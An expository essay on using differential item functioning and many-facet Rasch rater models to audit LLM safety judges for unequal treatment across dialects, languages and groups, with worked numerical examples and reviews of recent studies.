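Suppose a judge passes or fails each response on five equally difficult criteria, and lowers the focal group's log-odds of passing each one by 1. If a reference response has a 73% chance of passing each criterion, its expected total is 3.7. An equally good focal response has a 50% chance of passing each, so its expected total is 2.5.

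Matching on the total hides this penalty completely, because it compares each focal response with reference responses whose true quality is 1 logit lower. Among responses that pass exactly three of the five equally difficult criteria, the pass rate on each criterion is 60% in both groups. The analyst therefore finds no DIF and wrongly concludes that the focal group's responses are worse.

If the judge applies the penalty to only one criterion, matching on the total reveals the penalty but also creates false differences on the other criteria. Among focal responses that pass three criteria, the pass rate is now 36% on the penalised criterion and 66% on each of the others. The rates must still add up to three passes, so a shortfall on one criterion produces a surplus on the other four. Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*,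 call this surplus artificial DIF.

A similar distortion occurs in a Rasch model, an IRT model in which every criterion has the same slope, if the analyst centres the group differences at zero. The true shifts of −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 logits average −0.2, so after centring, the estimated shifts are −0.8 on the penalised criterion and +0.2 on each of the other four. If the judge penalises all five criteria by 1 logit, the average is −1 and every estimated shift is zero.

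Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, explain why with a short piece of algebra. In a Rasch model, the log-odds that a focal response passes criterion $j$ are the sum of its quality $\theta$, an intercept $d_j$ for the criterion, and the judge's shift $\delta_j$ for the focal group. For any number $c$,

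$$\theta+d_j+\delta_j=(\theta+c)+d_j+(\delta_j-c).$$

A judge that takes 1 logit off good responses therefore gives the same pattern of verdicts as a fair judge grading responses that are 1 logit worse. The analyst can still measure differences between criteria, because subtracting one shift from another cancels $c$. But if the shifts for two criteria differ by 1 logit, the judge could be too harsh on one or too lenient on the other.

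### Anchors, purification and robust scaling

To separate bias from quality without outside labels, the analyst has to assume something about the shifts. The most direct assumption is that one or more criteria, called anchors, are fair. Choosing the wrong anchor can be worse than having none. Wallin and Huang give an example of five items with true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst picks the fifth item as the anchor, the reported shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The most biased item now looks fair, and the three fair items look biased in the opposite direction.

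Robust scaling methods treat items with DIF as outliers from a common pattern, so the analyst doesn't have to name an anchor. One version chooses the value of $c$ that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts, which in a Rasch model sets the median shift to zero. In Wallin and Huang's example the median shift is already zero, so this method recovers the true shifts. It can fail when most items are biased in the same direction.

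The table compares three methods on the five-criterion judge, with a penalty of 1 logit on one, three or all five criteria.

| True shifts | Mean set to zero | Median set to zero | Criterion 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.8, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, +0.6, +0.6 | 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

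When three criteria are biased, the median method classifies the biased ones as fair and the fair ones as favouring the focal group. When five are biased, no method detects any bias in the judge.

Refining the matching standard by removing flagged items, also called purification, assumes that the remaining items are fair. Wallin and Huang point out that the procedure can settle on a stable set of items even when some of them are unfair. The order of removal also matters. Hagquist and Andrich analysed eight questions about psychosomatic problems that 11,068 Swedish pupils had answered, and five of the eight initially showed DIF between boys and girls. Starting with the question that had the largest DIF, they gave one question at a time separate parameters for each sex and reran the analysis after each change.

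Two of the five flagged questions, on backache and sleeping difficulties, turned out to have only artificial DIF. A question about irritability, which had seemed fair at first, had real DIF. Removing all five flagged questions at once would have discarded two sound questions and kept a biased one. The adjustments also reduced the estimated difference between boys and girls from 0.58 to 0.36 logits, so a good part of the apparent difference in health depended on how the researchers handled DIF.

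AI safety researchers face the same choice of anchors. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of AI models, and looked for prompts that were unusually likely to get an unsafe response in a particular language. They had no prompts known to work equally in all ten languages, so they chose as anchors the 40 whose parameters differed least between English and the other languages on Lord's test, and allowed even these to vary slightly. They describe the method as a heuristic.

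Zhang and colleagues' model has a separate term for each language's overall difficulty. If their judge, GPT-5.2, were stricter about every response in Swahili, the Swahili term would absorb the extra strictness, and the AI models would look less safe in that language. Only a comparison with human ratings could reveal this. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 300 responses and found substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.83), but they had just 30 responses per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for six of the nine languages other than English.

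### A panel of other judges

Verdicts from other language models are useful as a low-cost, independent standard only if those models make different mistakes from the judge under audit. However, several studies have found that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as

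$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The unanimous mistakes also leaned in one direction. About half came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

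Using a more varied panel has limited benefit because the judges still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges used the same prompt.

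If the panel's random errors are correlated, an auditor needs a larger panel. A shared bias against one group is more serious for a DIF analysis, because adding judges doesn't reduce it. Suppose the audited judge penalises a dialect by 1 logit and the panel penalises it by 0.8 on average. Matching on the panel's ratings would leave a difference of roughly 0.2 logits, which ETS would class as negligible, although the true penalty is large enough for class C. If the panel's penalty were 1.5 logits, the audited judge would seem to favour the dialect by about 0.5.

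These studies of correlated errors did not compare groups of users, so they don't establish that judges share a bias against any particular dialect or identity. They do undermine the argument that agreement among many judges rules out a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) notes that combining judges and checking their agreement can reduce random variation but can't remove a bias they all share. He asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour, then had people and a panel of three language models rate samples of that behaviour. On a trait he calls responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. This hints at a bias shared by the models, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was not corrected for multiple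 tests.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. In their October experiment, five judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. Han and Kim split each rubric into small clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite some of those clauses more clearly without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

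The rewriting raised agreement among the judges on the news summaries from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement with human experts did not detectably change, with rank correlation falling by 0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed in a way that met the study's criteria for an effect. The medical test was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

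Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear clause can be read in several ways, and without human labels the rewriting model has no information about which reading people had in mind. The rewritten clause may reflect a reading that all the judges can follow but the human raters never used. An auditor who used judges' agreement to refine a matching standard would run the same risk.

### Human labels

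People can supply a standard that does not come from a language model, but they have biases too. The DICES-350 dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google language model, into unsafe replies. Each of 104 people rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups of raters cannot come from the conversations. Asian raters judged 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, White raters 28.7%, and raters of other races 33.9%.

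In a model with a separate term for each rater and each conversation, White raters' log-odds of giving an "unsafe" rating were 1.05 lower than Asian raters' (p = 0.025). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −1.97 to −0.13, because there were only 25 White and 21 Asian raters. It applies only to the model's baseline topic, gender and sexuality, because the model lets the difference between races vary by topic.

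The evidence for that variation is weaker. On health conversations, the estimated difference between White and Asian raters shrinks to about 0.37 logits, but the change is not significant (p = 0.076). Raters of other races were relatively stricter than Asian raters on political topics (p = 0.062) and miscellaneous ones (p = 0.013). Only the last result is significant at the 5% level, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for as few as four tests.

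Rater strictness can bias a DIF analysis when it varies by topic. If an auditor hires raters who are stricter on every topic, more cases from both groups will move into the "unsafe" stratum, and the judge will look more lenient overall, but not necessarily toward one group. However, if the raters are stricter only about politics, and the focal group's cases are more often political, the raters will in effect hold that group to a stricter standard. A fair judge may then appear to favour the focal group because it passes political cases that the raters marked unsafe.

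Adding raters makes labels more consistent. In simulations with the DICES ratings, average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten. But adding raters from the same population doesn't remove any bias they share. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating a DIF analysis with different plausible matching standards. For a safety judge, this could mean calculating DIF once with Asian raters' labels and once with White raters' labels. If the judge looks biased under only one set, the finding depends on who did the rating.

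Using expert labels does not remove the problem, since physicians also disagree about medical answers. Even unbiased random errors in the labels can create apparent DIF, because the true quality of responses matched on noisy labels regresses toward different group averages.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. In DICES, experts classed a fifth of the conversations as debatable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the same rater considers more than one label reasonable, perhaps because context is missing or the rubric is vague. Most rating tasks still require one label, so the data do not show whether the rater was certain or just had to pick something.

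For example, suppose 40% of raters think a comment can only be toxic, 30% think it can only be harmless, and 30% think both readings are reasonable. If the raters in the last group split evenly when forced to choose, 55% of the labels will be "toxic". A judge with the same distribution of readings that always answers "toxic" when both are reasonable will give that label 70% of the time. The 15-point difference comes entirely from how the raters and the judge break ties.

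A judge that always flags ambiguous posts can look like it treats groups unequally if such posts are more common in one group. Suppose both readings are reasonable for 10% of the reference group's posts and 30% of the focal group's, perhaps because many words in the focal dialect have both a friendly and a hostile sense. If human raters split evenly on these posts, the judge will flag 5 percentage points more of the reference group's posts than they do, and 15 points more of the focal group's. The extra flags still matter to the people who receive them, but the remedy is a different policy for ambiguous posts, not a better understanding of the dialect.

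Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels cannot show how often raters found several answers reasonable, unless the instructions give each combination of reasonable answers its own option. They recommend letting raters select every label that could reasonably apply. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models, validating judges on forced-choice labels sometimes meant choosing a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked first on a toxicity task under their method but second to last under forced choice.

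In a DIF analysis, an auditor could use multiple labels to sort cases into three strata: those where only "safe" is reasonable, those where only "unsafe" is reasonable, and those where both are. A gap in either of the first two strata is much stronger evidence of a faulty judge than a gap found only in the third.

### One standard of safety or several

The definition of DIF assumes that "equally safe" means the same thing for both groups. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of AI safety.

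AI companies have moved some way toward a common standard. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others helped develop a shared list of 13 hazard categories for benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. A common standard makes comparisons possible. Zhang and colleagues could compare AI models' safety across ten languages only because they graded every response on one rubric. A common standard also protects people from getting less safe responses because of who they are. For example, an overdose of blood-pressure tablets is equally dangerous whichever dialect the patient writes in, so responses should meet the same safety standard in every dialect.

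Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, argue that no universal definition of safety exists. They point out that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but acceptable elsewhere, and that a journalist may need descriptions of violence that a general-purpose chatbot should not produce. On this view, applying one standard everywhere imposes its writer's idea of safety on everyone.

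The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same verdicts. A judge might flag 5% of a set of questions about wine in French and 5% of the same questions in Arabic. Under a single standard that permits the questions, it shows no DIF. If the Arabic version of the service prohibits them, the judge misses 95% of the violations there. A second judge that flags 5% of the French questions and 90% of the Arabic ones has an 85-point gap under the single standard, but comes close to following both local policies.

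Under the contextual view, an auditor could explain away almost any gap by declaring that the groups have different standards. Auditors can guard against this by tying each standard to a setting, such as a country's law or a newsroom's policy, and fixing it before they look at the verdicts. This would justify stricter treatment of alcohol for users in a particular country, but not for everyone who writes in Arabic.

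Statistical tests cannot show which differences are legitimate. In the Swedish survey, girls reported more stomach aches than boys with the same overall level of psychosomatic problems, and Hagquist and Andrich suggest that menstrual pain may be the reason. Whether to adjust for this depends on whether such pain belongs in the definition of psychosomatic problems. Similarly, before calculating DIF, evaluators need to decide whether a rule about alcohol belongs in the definition of safety. A single standard seems easiest to justify for physical dangers and hardest to justify for taboos.

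A judge may not apply a local standard even if the auditor chooses one. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety, such as one that made any sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. Leaving out the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they relied mainly on ideas of safety from their training.

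When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently follow much more of the new policy than they had applied when the task was about safety. A gap measured against local labels may therefore come from a judge applying one fixed standard to everyone, and rewriting the policy in its prompt may not close the gap.

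## Differential item functioning studies of automated scores and benchmark questions

Researchers have run DIF in its original form both on scores that models give to people's answers and on answers that models give to test questions. The scores are more like a safety judge's verdicts, but two of the studies of answers used safety benchmarks.

### A BERT model that scores speaking tests

In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to score spoken English and looked for DIF by gender and first language. Their data came from 15,000 American pupils learning English, 8,377 in grades 2 and 3 and 6,623 in grades 9 to 12.

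The items were three speaking questions for each age band. Human raters scored the answers, and BERT was trained on those scores to grade automatic transcripts. The reference groups were Spanish speakers for first language and boys for gender. The nine focal language groups included speakers of Arabic, Mandarin and Marshallese.

Kwako and colleagues matched pupils on their proficiency in listening, reading and writing, divided into ten strata. Leaving out the speaking questions kept biased speaking scores from distorting the matching. They then divided the standardized mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores. Under the convention they followed, a result below 0.17 is weak and one of 0.25 or more is strong.

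In grades 9 to 12, the human scores already showed moderate DIF by first language, with an average size of 0.196 when direction is ignored. BERT's DIF was 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.011 to 0.039), an increase of about an eighth. The difference between BERT and the human raters was not significant for any single language group. DIF by gender was weak, and BERT did not detectably increase it.

The DIF in the human scores may reflect real differences in speaking ability rather than bias. In grades 9 to 12, pupils from nearly every other language group got higher speaking scores than Spanish speakers with the same non-speaking proficiency. Matching pupils on non-speaking proficiency cannot separate a real difference in speaking from unfair scoring. The comparison between BERT and the human raters avoids this problem because both scored the same answers. This comparison is the same subtraction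 that *aiDIF* performs.

BERT received only transcripts, so accents could not affect its output directly. It could still have learned a human bias against wording common in one language group.

Other studies use standards that would hide a bias learned from human raters. One fairness measure in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) compares the machine's errors between groups of students whose essays got the same human score. A machine that copied the human raters' bias exactly would show no difference between groups on this measure.

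Comparing averages without any matching causes the opposite problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity classifier gave texts in African American English an average score of 0.279 and texts in Standard American English an average of 0.148, and calls this a clear bias. But the two collections contain different texts, and one may include more insults, so the gap could be partly or wholly impact.

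### Benchmark questions in several languages

Translation can change how hard a test question is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such changes in two translated benchmarks. They used all 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages, and 400 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from Global MMLU in seven languages. They treated each question as an item and each language as a group, with English as the reference group. About 100 small open models answered every question in every language.

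Dhar and colleagues fitted a separate Rasch model in each language to estimate each question's difficulty in logits. They could not match on raw scores because a model that scores lower in Swahili may know less Swahili, or the translated questions may be harder. To put each language on the English scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. For example, if the anchors are on average 0.8 logits harder in Swahili than in English and another question is 2.0 logits harder, that question's corrected shift is 1.2 logits.

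After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, an average of 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed DIF relative to English. The mean absolute shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 24% chance if translation made it 1.14 logits harder, and an 18% chance at 1.50 logits. ETS's class C starts at about 0.64 logits.

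Swahili substantially raises the MMLU averages. In Swahili, 69.1% of questions showed DIF, with a mean shift of 2.67 logits, compared with averages of 24.3% and 1.27 logits for the other five languages. Random error also inflates the mean shift because the mean ignores direction. With about 100 models, random error would produce a mean shift of at least 0.2 logits even if no question had DIF.

The choice of anchors is a bigger uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also used the most stable items as anchors in their study of harmful prompts. They tested their method on simulated data in which half of the prompts had DIF. When equal numbers of prompts became harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the affected prompts became harder, 60% of the anchors had DIF, which is worse than choosing at random. Nearly half of the MGSM questions were flagged, so the estimates could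 be far from correct if most of the shifts go in one direction.

Checking only whether questions keep their order of difficulty can miss DIF, because questions can stay in roughly the same order while the differences in difficulty between them change. Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty rankings of science questions agreed more closely across languages than those of other subjects. Yet 45.1% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed DIF, compared with 23.5% in the humanities.

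### Questions on which students and chatbots diverge

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They analyzed 22 questions from a high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students and 40 from the quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. For each question, they matched respondents by their scores on all the other questions.

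Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. The chatbots did better than equally able students on four of the flagged chemistry questions and worse on the other six. One of the four was about conservation of mass, which 97.9% of chatbot runs and 48.4% of students answered correctly. Chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions thought the chatbots had trouble with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

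The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged many more questions than logistic regression did, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam. Its reported directions are unreliable, because they were the opposite of those from logistic regression on all 20 questions that both methods flagged. Noise would not produce such a regular pattern, so the most likely cause is an odds ratio that was reversed in the code or in its interpretation. The logistic results for chemistry also agree with the raw averages on every flagged question.

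To check for false flags, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy to use alone. On the entrance exam, though, it produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests, or about 3%, below the 5% expected at its significance level. Logistic regression produced none on that exam, but in chemistry it repeatedly gave false flags on three questions whose scores had almost no correlation with the rest of the test.

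This check does not account for the fact that 20 runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to 20 independent students. If any two runs of the same chatbot had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges would count its 20 runs as about 1.9 independent runs, and all 120 runs as about 11. Random samples of real students don't contain these near-duplicates, so the check probably understates the risk of false flags. An auditor would make the same mistake by running a safety judge repeatedly on the same responses and counting each verdict as new evidence.

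### Safety benchmarks with a fixed judge

Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 HarmBench requests under their stricter cutoff when they matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a single estimate of their overall tendency to refuse. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. When they matched the models separately on each type, the number of flags fell to one.

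One explanation is that a single score mixes different behaviours. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends partly on what it has memorised, so two models with the same overall score could differ on requests for such text. But the narrower scores come from the same requests that the analysis is testing, and may hide real differences between the developers.

The judges could also cause DIF in such a study. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored all the responses, and a model passed a request only if both gave its response a perfect score. If one of them marked down the way a developer's models refused certain requests, those requests would show DIF between developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherit any bias in the judges.

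Zhang and colleagues checked whether judge error could explain the DIF in their study of prompts in ten languages. Two more language models judged 9,450 responses that GPT-5.2 had already scored. The judges disagreed about whether responses were safe on 17.7% of the 100 prompts with the largest DIF, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Across all prompts, the correlation between disagreement and the size of the DIF was only 0.10. Disagreement between judges therefore explains little of the DIF, although this check would not detect an error that all three judges shared. Some of the largest shifts probably came from bad translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

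The Mantel-Haenszel procedure worked poorly on these data. It gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language, because some strata had too few cases or none. Almost all the prompts fell into ETS class C when classified by their worst results. ETS set its class limits for small differences between groups of students, and the limits are of little use for ranking problems when nearly every item exceeds them.

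### What carries over to safety judges

No published study appears to have run a classical DIF analysis of a safety judge by dialect or health literacy. None turns up in preprints, where most work on AI judges is published, though a medical journal could contain one. The studies above come close, but their data differ from those of a typical safety audit.

| Study | Items | Respondents | Source of the scores |
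|---|---|---|---|
| Kwako and colleagues | 3 speaking questions per age band | 15,000 pupils | Human raters and BERT |
| Dhar and colleagues | 250 and 400 questions | About 100 models | Answer key |
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | 22 and 40 questions | Students and 120 chatbot runs | Answer key |
| Stewart and colleagues | 398 harmful requests | 32 models from two developers | Two fixed judges |
| Zhang and colleagues | 315 harmful prompts | 61 model configurations | One main judge |
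| Typical safety audit | One or a few criteria | Hundreds or thousands of responses | The judge under audit |

A safety auditor can usually collect plenty of responses, but criteria and judges are scarcer. If the judge gives only one safe-or-unsafe verdict, the auditor has no score on other items to match on and no other criteria to use as anchors, so the matching standard has to come from outside the judge.

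The BERT study is the best template for such an audit, though it is the oldest of the five. It needed only three items because its standard for matching examinees came from other parts of the exam. A chatbot's reply has no second measure of its safety, so the auditor has to pay experts to provide one.

Large collections of benchmark results do not fill this gap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gathered responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, but each benchmark's own judge scored the responses. If a judge is too harsh on certain prompts, those prompts will appear more difficult than they are. Adding more models makes the difficulty estimates more precise but does not reveal the judge's error.

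An auditor could try to create more items by rewording the judge's instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treated the graded texts as respondents and four versions of a grading prompt as items: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. This design can show whether trivial changes in the prompt affect the scores. It is much less suited to detecting bias against a dialect, because the judge would probably apply that bias under all four versions, and matching texts on the combined score would hide it.

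Creating more raters by giving one model many personas has a similar weakness. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared a model's simulated survey answers with those of real people. When the model answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human data implied. Relative to the other questions, two questions about malware were also 1.8 logits harder for the simulated respondents than for people. Simulated raters could therefore add biases to an audit while making it look more precise than it is.

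Separate human and AI panels are more informative, but overall agreement between them isn't enough to show equal treatment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the panels could agree on the quality of the cases and still differ on which ones were hard to judge. If the cases that are hard only for the AI judges are concentrated in one dialect, cases in that dialect will get less accurate verdicts. When several judges score the same responses, rater models can estimate how strict each judge is toward each group.

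## Rater models applied to language models that rate hate speech and essays

A raw score combines how harmful a case is, how much the criterion demands and how strict the rater is. Rater models, which exam researchers developed for human markers, estimate these separately. In 2026, two large studies applied rater models to nine language models that rated hateful comments and 12 that graded school essays.

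### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician John Michael Linacre described in 1989. It adds a term for the rater to the ordinary Rasch model. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used it to build a scale of hatefulness from human ratings of social media comments. Let $X_{nij}$ be the rating that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ on criterion $i$. Their model is then

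$$\ln\frac{P(X_{nij}=k)}{P(X_{nij}=k-1)}=\theta_n-(\delta_i+\alpha_j+\tau_k).$$

The left side is the log-odds of rating $k$ rather than the next rating down. The table shows the calculation of the right side step by step for an invented comment, with "strongly agree" as the higher rating and "agree" as the lower.

| Term | Meaning | Example value | Log-odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_n$ | Hatefulness of the comment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
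| $\delta_i$ | Difficulty of the criterion; "calls for genocide" is harder to meet than "insulting" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha_j$ | The rater's threshold | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| $\tau_k$ | Extra difficulty of the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At log-odds of 0.2, a rater choosing between these two answers has a 55% chance of picking "strongly agree". If the rater's threshold were 1 logit higher, the chance would be 31%.

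Exam researchers call $\alpha$ "severity" because a marker with a high $\alpha$ gives low marks. The word is confusing for hate speech, where a high rating means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater lets more comments pass. Here $\alpha$ is easier to understand as a flagging threshold.

Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 people in the United States rate 50,070 comments on ten criteria, ranging from sentiment and respect to dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Each person rated 26 comments, six of which came from a small reference set that many others also rated. Without this overlap, the model could not distinguish a rater with a low threshold for calling comments hateful from one who happened to receive hateful comments.

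The model allows raters to disagree. Kennedy and colleagues point out that two raters with very different thresholds should rate the same comment differently. But the model assumes that each rater applies one threshold to every comment. A judge with one threshold for comments about Muslims and another for comments about gay people violates that assumption, and adding a term to the model can measure the difference between the two thresholds.

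### Adding a term for unequal treatment

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) shows how to study five rater effects, including differential rater functioning, under the name differential leniency or severity. Eckes found that human raters of a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in strictness but showed no gender bias as a group.

To measure it, the analyst adds an interaction $\beta_{jm}$ between rater $j$ and group $m$:

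$$\ln\frac{P(X_{nijm}=k)}{P(X_{nijm}=k-1)}=\theta_n-(\delta_i+\alpha_j+\tau_k+\beta_{jm}).$$

The rater's threshold for group $m$ is now $\alpha_j+\beta_{jm}$. A negative $\beta_{jm}$ means the rater flags this group's cases more readily than its general threshold predicts.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe two alternatives to this design in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. One is to fit the model separately to each group's cases, holding the criteria's difficulties constant, and compare each rater's thresholds between groups. The other is to sort the raters into groups as well and estimate one interaction for each pairing of rater group and case group. The second method needs far fewer terms when there are thousands of raters, but it does not identify which individual raters treat groups differently.

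Facets, a common program for these models, estimates the interaction in two stages, according to Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*. It first estimates the main terms and fixes them. It then subtracts the ratings those terms predict from the actual ratings, which leaves the residuals. As a first approximation, the interaction is the sum of the residuals divided by the statistical information in the ratings, which is $p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no verdict with probability $p$.

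Suppose the main terms give a judge a 40% probability of flagging each of 100 comments about one group, and the judge flags 52. The residuals sum to 12 and the information sums to 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24, so the judge's threshold for this group is about 12/24 = 0.5 logits lower than its general threshold. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.2 logits, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

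An effect of 0.5 logits is an odds ratio of $e^{0.5}$ = 1.65, so the judge's odds of flagging a comment about this group are 1.65 times what its general threshold implies. The change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of a flag at the general threshold | Chance with a threshold 0.5 logits lower |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% |
| 40% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 93.7% |

The interaction terms are relative to the judge's own average. Suppose a judge treats comments about one group exactly as people do, but its threshold for an equally large second group is 0.5 logits lower. Its estimated general threshold will be about 0.25 logits below the human one, with interactions of roughly +0.25 for the first group and −0.25 for the second. The positive term alone would be misleading, because the judge isn't more lenient toward the first group than people are. The 0.5-logit difference between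 the two terms is safer to report.

A single interaction also measures only uniform differences. Like the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, it would miss a judge that flags too many safe responses and too few harmful ones in one dialect, because the positive and negative residuals cancel out.

Averaging the absolute residuals can reveal such a judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* did this for 17 open language models and eight people who rated news summaries. By this measure, factual consistency was hard to judge in 74.7% of cases for the models and 50.8% for the people, while coherence was hard to judge in 34.8% of cases for the models and 57.3% for the people. An auditor could make the same comparison between dialects.

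### The AI Security Institute's regression framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published a more general method for studying automated graders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, predict each score from a regression that can include the grader, the answering model, the question and the length of the response. Adapted to compare groups, the model would be

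$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{score}\le s)=c_s-\phi,\qquad \phi=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{grader}}+\beta_{\text{group}}+\beta_{\text{grader, group}}.$$

The cutpoints $c_s$ divide a continuous hidden scale into the available scores, much as $\tau_k$ does in the Rasch model. The Rasch equation compares each rating with the one just below it, whereas this equation compares all scores up to $s$ with all higher ones, but this difference matters little in practice. More importantly, the Rasch model estimates the quality of every case, and the basic regression doesn't.

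The regression can still separate impact from unequal judging if every grader scores the same responses. When one group's responses are worse, all graders should score them lower, and the group term absorbs the difference. The last term then measures how much a given judge departs from the other graders for that group. Like *aiDIF*, this comparison cannot detect a bias that all the graders share.

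Dubois and colleagues use this kind of interaction to look for self-preference, where a judge gives higher scores to responses from its own model family. In their simulated data, two automated graders each appear to favour their own family, although the intervals partly overlap. They estimate a separate term for each combination of grader and answering model without forcing the terms to add up to zero. Changes in a grader's general strictness can therefore be offset by changes in its combination terms without affecting the predicted scores, and the priors partly determine the split between them. An auditor using this design should compare one judge's gap between groups with another's, because that comparison does not depend on the split.

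The regression is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior assumption about each term. The prior for interactions is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 logit. In the example above, with an estimate of 0.5 logits and a standard error of 0.2, this prior would lower the estimate only to 0.48. If there were so few comments that the standard error was 1 logit, the prior would halve the estimate to 0.25. A second layer of priors treats human graders and automated graders as two populations, so the estimate for a grader with few ratings also draws on data from other graders of its type.

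Dubois and colleagues also suggest testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The analyst chooses a range around zero, such as −0.18 to 0.18 logits, and concludes that two graders are practically equivalent if the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. That range is much stricter than the ETS scale, where anything below 0.43 logits is negligible. The test also requires more data. In the example, even a judge with an estimated difference of exactly zero would need nearly 500 comments about the group, instead of 100, to pass.

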